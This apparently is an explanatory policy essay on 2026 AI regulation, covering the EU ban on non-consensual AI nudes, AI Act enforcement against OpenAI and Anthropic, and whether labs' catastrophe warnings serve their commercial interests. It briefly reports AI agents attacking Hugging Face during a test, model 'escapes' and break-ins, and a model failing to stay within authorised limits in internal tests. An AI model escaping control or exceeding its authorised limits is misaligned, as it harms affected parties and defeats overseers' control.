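The law that postponed the high-risk duties also created the EU's newest protection against a present harm. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that, from 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. An outcry over Grok's images of women and girls prompted the ban, which came less than a year after the outcry began. Legislators passed it while also dealing with advanced models throughout that period.

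*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes two situations in which selling a system that can produce such images is illegal. The first is when making the images is the system's purpose. The second, which applies to general image tools such as Grok's, is when the images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of the design and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A company doesn't break the law simply because its software could produce the images. But the firm thinks a company would struggle to defend itself by pointing only to terms of use that forbid them.

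If maximum fines reflect priorities, the EU does not put the future harm of losing control of AI ahead of the present harm of non-consensual nudes. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion for selling a prohibited image generator, but no more than €600 million for failing to manage the risk of losing control of a large model.

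Enforcement has started slowly. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about these apps. According to UA.News, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible that day. A first-day count is a harsh test of any law, but countries without a permanent regulator will struggle to do much better. The lack of regulators also helped delay the high-risk duties.

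### A law that may not reach the laboratory

Rules on loss of control also have an enforcement problem. After the attack on Hugging Face and the three break-ins by Anthropic's models, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and monitored their systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that her officials had sent more specific questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

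News reports have described these questions as an investigation, which overstates how far the case had gone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources for its claim that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings, perhaps in December but possibly not until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the companies' answers to the second round arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

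The act may not apply at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about what the act covers. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

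The dispute matters to anyone worried about runaway AI because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. If the companies' lawyers are right, the act protects against loss of control only once a company sells a model, and a dangerous system could escape before then. The official's reading would close only part of this gap, since the law would begin to apply after the escape. It would be odd to say that such a law sacrificed protection from present harms to guard against runaway AI.

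The Commission now faces political pressure both to enforce the act and to hold back. Uuk's newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter urging EU leaders to use every power in the act against the laboratories, including fines and removal from the market. The newsletter also notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, which gives the Commission a diplomatic reason to hesitate, regardless of how it ranks the harms.

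### What might have happened otherwise

Counting laws, like counting newspaper articles, leaves out what would have happened otherwise. A legislature that passed five laws on deepfakes might have passed seven if nobody had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

Comparing states is not much help. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk and several on present harms, while many other states have passed few of either. Interest in runaway AI may encourage laws on deepfakes, but it is just as likely that these states regulate technology more than others do and would have passed the deepfake laws anyway.

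In August 2024, while SB 1047 dominated the news about AI in California, the legislator who had introduced another bill, AB 2930, withdrew it. AB 2930 would have made companies test automated decision systems for discrimination, and amendments had just narrowed it to employment. An earlier version, AB 331, had already failed in committee in May 2023, nine months before SB 1047 existed. Business groups opposed both versions, and their opposition accounts for both failures, whereas distraction by SB 1047 could account for only the second.

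Facial recognition has a similar history. No American measure in the table would have stopped Detroit's police from arresting Robert Williams. Members of Congress proposed a moratorium on federal use of the technology in June 2020 and reintroduced it more than once without success. Resistance to the moratorium predates the extinction warnings by three years, so the warnings can't have created it, although they might have made it easier for later politicians to neglect the issue.

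Fear of runaway AI may also have helped people worried about other harms from AI. California's SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, set rules for reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and an employee could use such protection to reveal a danger that has nothing to do with superintelligence. But the law's main protections cover catastrophic dangers and violations of the act itself, so they would do little for someone who discovered a biased hiring tool.

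The AI Office may soon provide better evidence than any of these laws. It supervises the largest models and shares responsibility for the ban on intimate deepfakes, so its managers will have to divide staff between overseeing OpenAI and Anthropic and policing undressing apps. If they moved staff from the apps to the AI companies after another warning about extinction, and complaints from victims then went unanswered, that would be a documented case of neglecting present harms to address future ones.

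## Who gains when AI companies warn of catastrophe?

Some of the companies that the AI Office supervises have been asking governments for stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally reaching an agreement that would include China.

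Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Salon described such warnings as "an accountability sink coupled with an investor pitch".

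### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A licence that costs an established company little may keep new competitors out.

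Regulatory capture can happen even when some of a rule's supporters are sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists believed drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, casting people who sincerely feared the technology as the Baptists and executives who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules, so his account needs the same scrutiny as the warnings he criticises.

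The general charge that warnings serve the companies is too vague to test, but it contains four narrower claims.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings attract investment | Companies raise more after warning than their sales would explain | Warnings lower their value or delay fundraising |
| Warnings win influence | Governments adopt what the executives propose | Governments listen politely and refuse |
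| Warnings replace law with promises | Companies offer voluntary measures and resist enforceable ones | Companies support laws that could stop their own projects |
| Warnings burden smaller rivals | Companies favour rules that cost challengers more | Companies favour rules that exempt challengers |

### What investors did

Markets reopened on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, closed 3.3 per cent lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares, so the nearest guide to OpenAI's value was the share price of SoftBank, one of its main investors. SoftBank's shares fell 10.7 per cent in Tokyo, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026).

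However, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning. The analyst Gil Luria told her that these companies could stop building data centres if progress slowed, and keep earning from those they had. He also doubted that anybody was slowing down, since no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training. Oil prices and interest rates were rising on the same day, so the essay can't account for every fall in share prices.

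Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, citing safety, while Anthropic went ahead with its listing, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's delay fits poorly with the charge that AI companies profit from fear, and Anthropic's decision fits it better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a newsletter about that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

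Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had hoped for. The sale and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion, the largest sum in history. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each. They kept about a tenth of the company. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) values their stakes at nearly $150 billion, so a 1 per cent move in the share price changes their wealth by about $1.5 billion.

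That is an enormous interest, but it doesn't show that the warnings raised the price. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 1,300 per cent in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and investors would have noticed that anyway. Their estimates of the company's value also fell between the essay and the listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports a fall from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares dropped on 5 November. The evidence shows only that investors will buy shares in a company that warns of catastrophe, which is a much weaker claim than the charge.

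The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* relies on timing instead, claiming that each of this year's warnings came close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei's first essay came ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after the listing. But if a company has one such event every three weeks, every day of the year falls within ten days of one, and a warning issued on a random day would look suspicious too.

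Warnings may help companies more with recruitment than with investors. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who thinks the doomsday arguments are science fiction, says in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the arguments help laboratories attract certain kinds of people. Amodei partly agrees, writing in his second essay that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He sees this as a way to make rivals behave better, and it may be, but it also means a reputation for caution has commercial value.

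### Lobbying in public and in private

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable AI systems. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act that would have affected its own products. The third claim predicts this pattern, in which a company asks for regulation in general but resists a specific law.

More companies took positions on regulation in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, the vetoed bill on catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen's investment firm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of them, it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, even though it would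 have covered his own company. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour.

If the warnings had been a joint plan to obtain regulation that helped the companies, they should have been more enthusiastic about a bill aimed at preventing catastrophe. Their opposition suggests that most of them found its requirements too burdensome. It is also embarrassing for executives who had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier, because it raises the question of which binding rule they would have accepted.

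Anthropic endorsed the lighter SB 53 in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI later supported SB 813, another California bill. As first introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That could improve safety if the certifiers were strict, but if they competed for customers by being lenient, companies would get legal protection with little effort.

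On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. A national law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can cancel stricter state laws, so companies may support national rules for opposite reasons. Anthropic's position has been inconsistent. Tech Trenches, citing Politico, describes a draft bill that the company promoted in Congress in October. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and critics said it would cancel parts of SB 53. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise that language.

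By 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees with both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on his blog, thezvi. These positions are hard to explain as a bid for legal protection. The leak may have pushed Anthropic towards them, in which case publicity was more effective than trusting the company.

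### Money on both sides of the election

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, but not all on the same side. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) describes the donors, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
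|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Leading donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million that one arm raised |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

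Bores lost his primary in June, although the side that wanted stricter rules had spent almost twice as much on him. The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's finding that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

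Brockman's donations make OpenAI's position unclear. Its chief executive was asking for a slowdown while Brockman, its president, was among the largest donors to a group that wanted light regulation. These positions are compatible if OpenAI mainly wants one national law in place of many state laws. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a New York Times report that Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, but gives no reason.

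Anthropic's spending is consistent with both sincere fear and a wish for rules that suit the company. It does rule out the simplest version of the charge, that the whole industry talks about extinction to get the same favours from government. Some of the industry's richest investors paid to defeat the politicians who took that talk most seriously.

### Promises in place of law

The best evidence that warnings can lead to weak rules is the accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, he described it as an agreement to "self-police".

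The companies are not solely to blame for this. Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax and rejected a slowdown, so a voluntary accord may have been the most anyone could get from him. Amodei also asked for more after signing it. In his second essay, he proposed letting regulators block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

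On the second claim, the executives got much attention but few of the laws they asked for. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-backed Global Times also rejected the slowdown, calling it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

The promise to admit evaluators shows how companies can scale back a voluntary measure. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

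The evaluators' independence is also a problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that foundation, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can also replace it, though none of this shows that either organisation would hide a danger.

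### What the pauses cost

A warning is more believable when the speaker loses something by giving it. By its own account, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

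A company earns nothing from a shelved product, and rivals can use the time to catch up. But OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and lost it customers. The pauses are good evidence that the company took the faults seriously, but weaker evidence that it expects human extinction, because a carmaker would also withdraw a model with faulty brakes.

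Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when the work begins. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise can't show that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, but investors plainly didn't consider it a disaster.

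### Would the rules hurt smaller rivals?

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, because only rich companies could afford to comply. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, for example, Anthropic would spend about 0.15 per cent of its annual revenue on them, based on the $16.3 billion it took in over six months. A challenger with annual revenue of $200 million would spend 25 per cent.

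Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so the challenger would pay nothing until its models were among the most capable. This answers the complaint made on behalf of small firms that build ordinary products, but a company trying to overtake Anthropic would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

His waiting period could instead help the leading company's competitors. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one. If only the leader has such a model, only the leader has to wait, and the others gain up to 90 days. The analyst Dan Ives said in September that Meta and others could use a slowdown to catch up.

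Coordination between the leading companies is a stronger reason for concern. Amodei wants them to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which may require an exemption from competition law. Companies that agree to restrict what they produce can usually charge more for it. A government could reduce this danger by setting the limits itself and letting the companies keep competing on price. Timothy Noah (2026), in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, objects more broadly to Anthropic and OpenAI designing AI regulation, though he thinks Trump is foolish to say that none is needed.

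### People who gain from dismissing the danger

Chipmakers lose sales if their customers stop building data centres, and investors in young AI companies lose money if regulation delays a product. Trump presents AI as a race with China that America has to win, and a serious risk of extinction would make that position harder to defend.

Other politicians gain from alarm about AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. A candidate could therefore gain votes by warning about AI without holding a view on superintelligence.

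Several prominent warnings came from people who gave up money or had none at stake. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good described the danger in the 1960s, decades before OpenAI was founded. These people could still have wanted attention or been wrong, but commercial motives at most explain why companies repeat the idea, not where it came from.

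### Motive and truth

A financial interest is a good reason to check what Amodei says about AI, but it doesn't mean he is wrong. Drug companies also profit when people believe their medicines work, and many of the medicines do work. Regulators respond to that conflict of interest by requiring trials.

A hypothetical calculation shows how self-interest can weaken a warning as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI poses a grave danger. You believe a company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings are also useful publicity. The company's warning would raise your estimate to about 7 per cent (0.045 ÷ 0.615). Suppose instead that the warning came from an independent scientist, who would warn 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and only 10 per cent of the time if it weren't.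 Her warning would raise your estimate from 5 per cent to 24 per cent.

If Anthropic would warn of the danger whether or not it existed, its warning isn't evidence either way. A reader who put the probability at 5 per cent beforehand has no reason to raise or lower it, even if they are completely cynical about the company. The same applies to an investor who would call the danger imaginary whether or not it was.

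Evidence that outsiders can examine is more reliable than anyone's assurances. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and, according to Tech Trenches, found that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. This supports one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers still have to trust a company whose founders own $150 billion of its shares. A regulator with a legal right to see the full record could check the finding without judging Amodei's sincerity.
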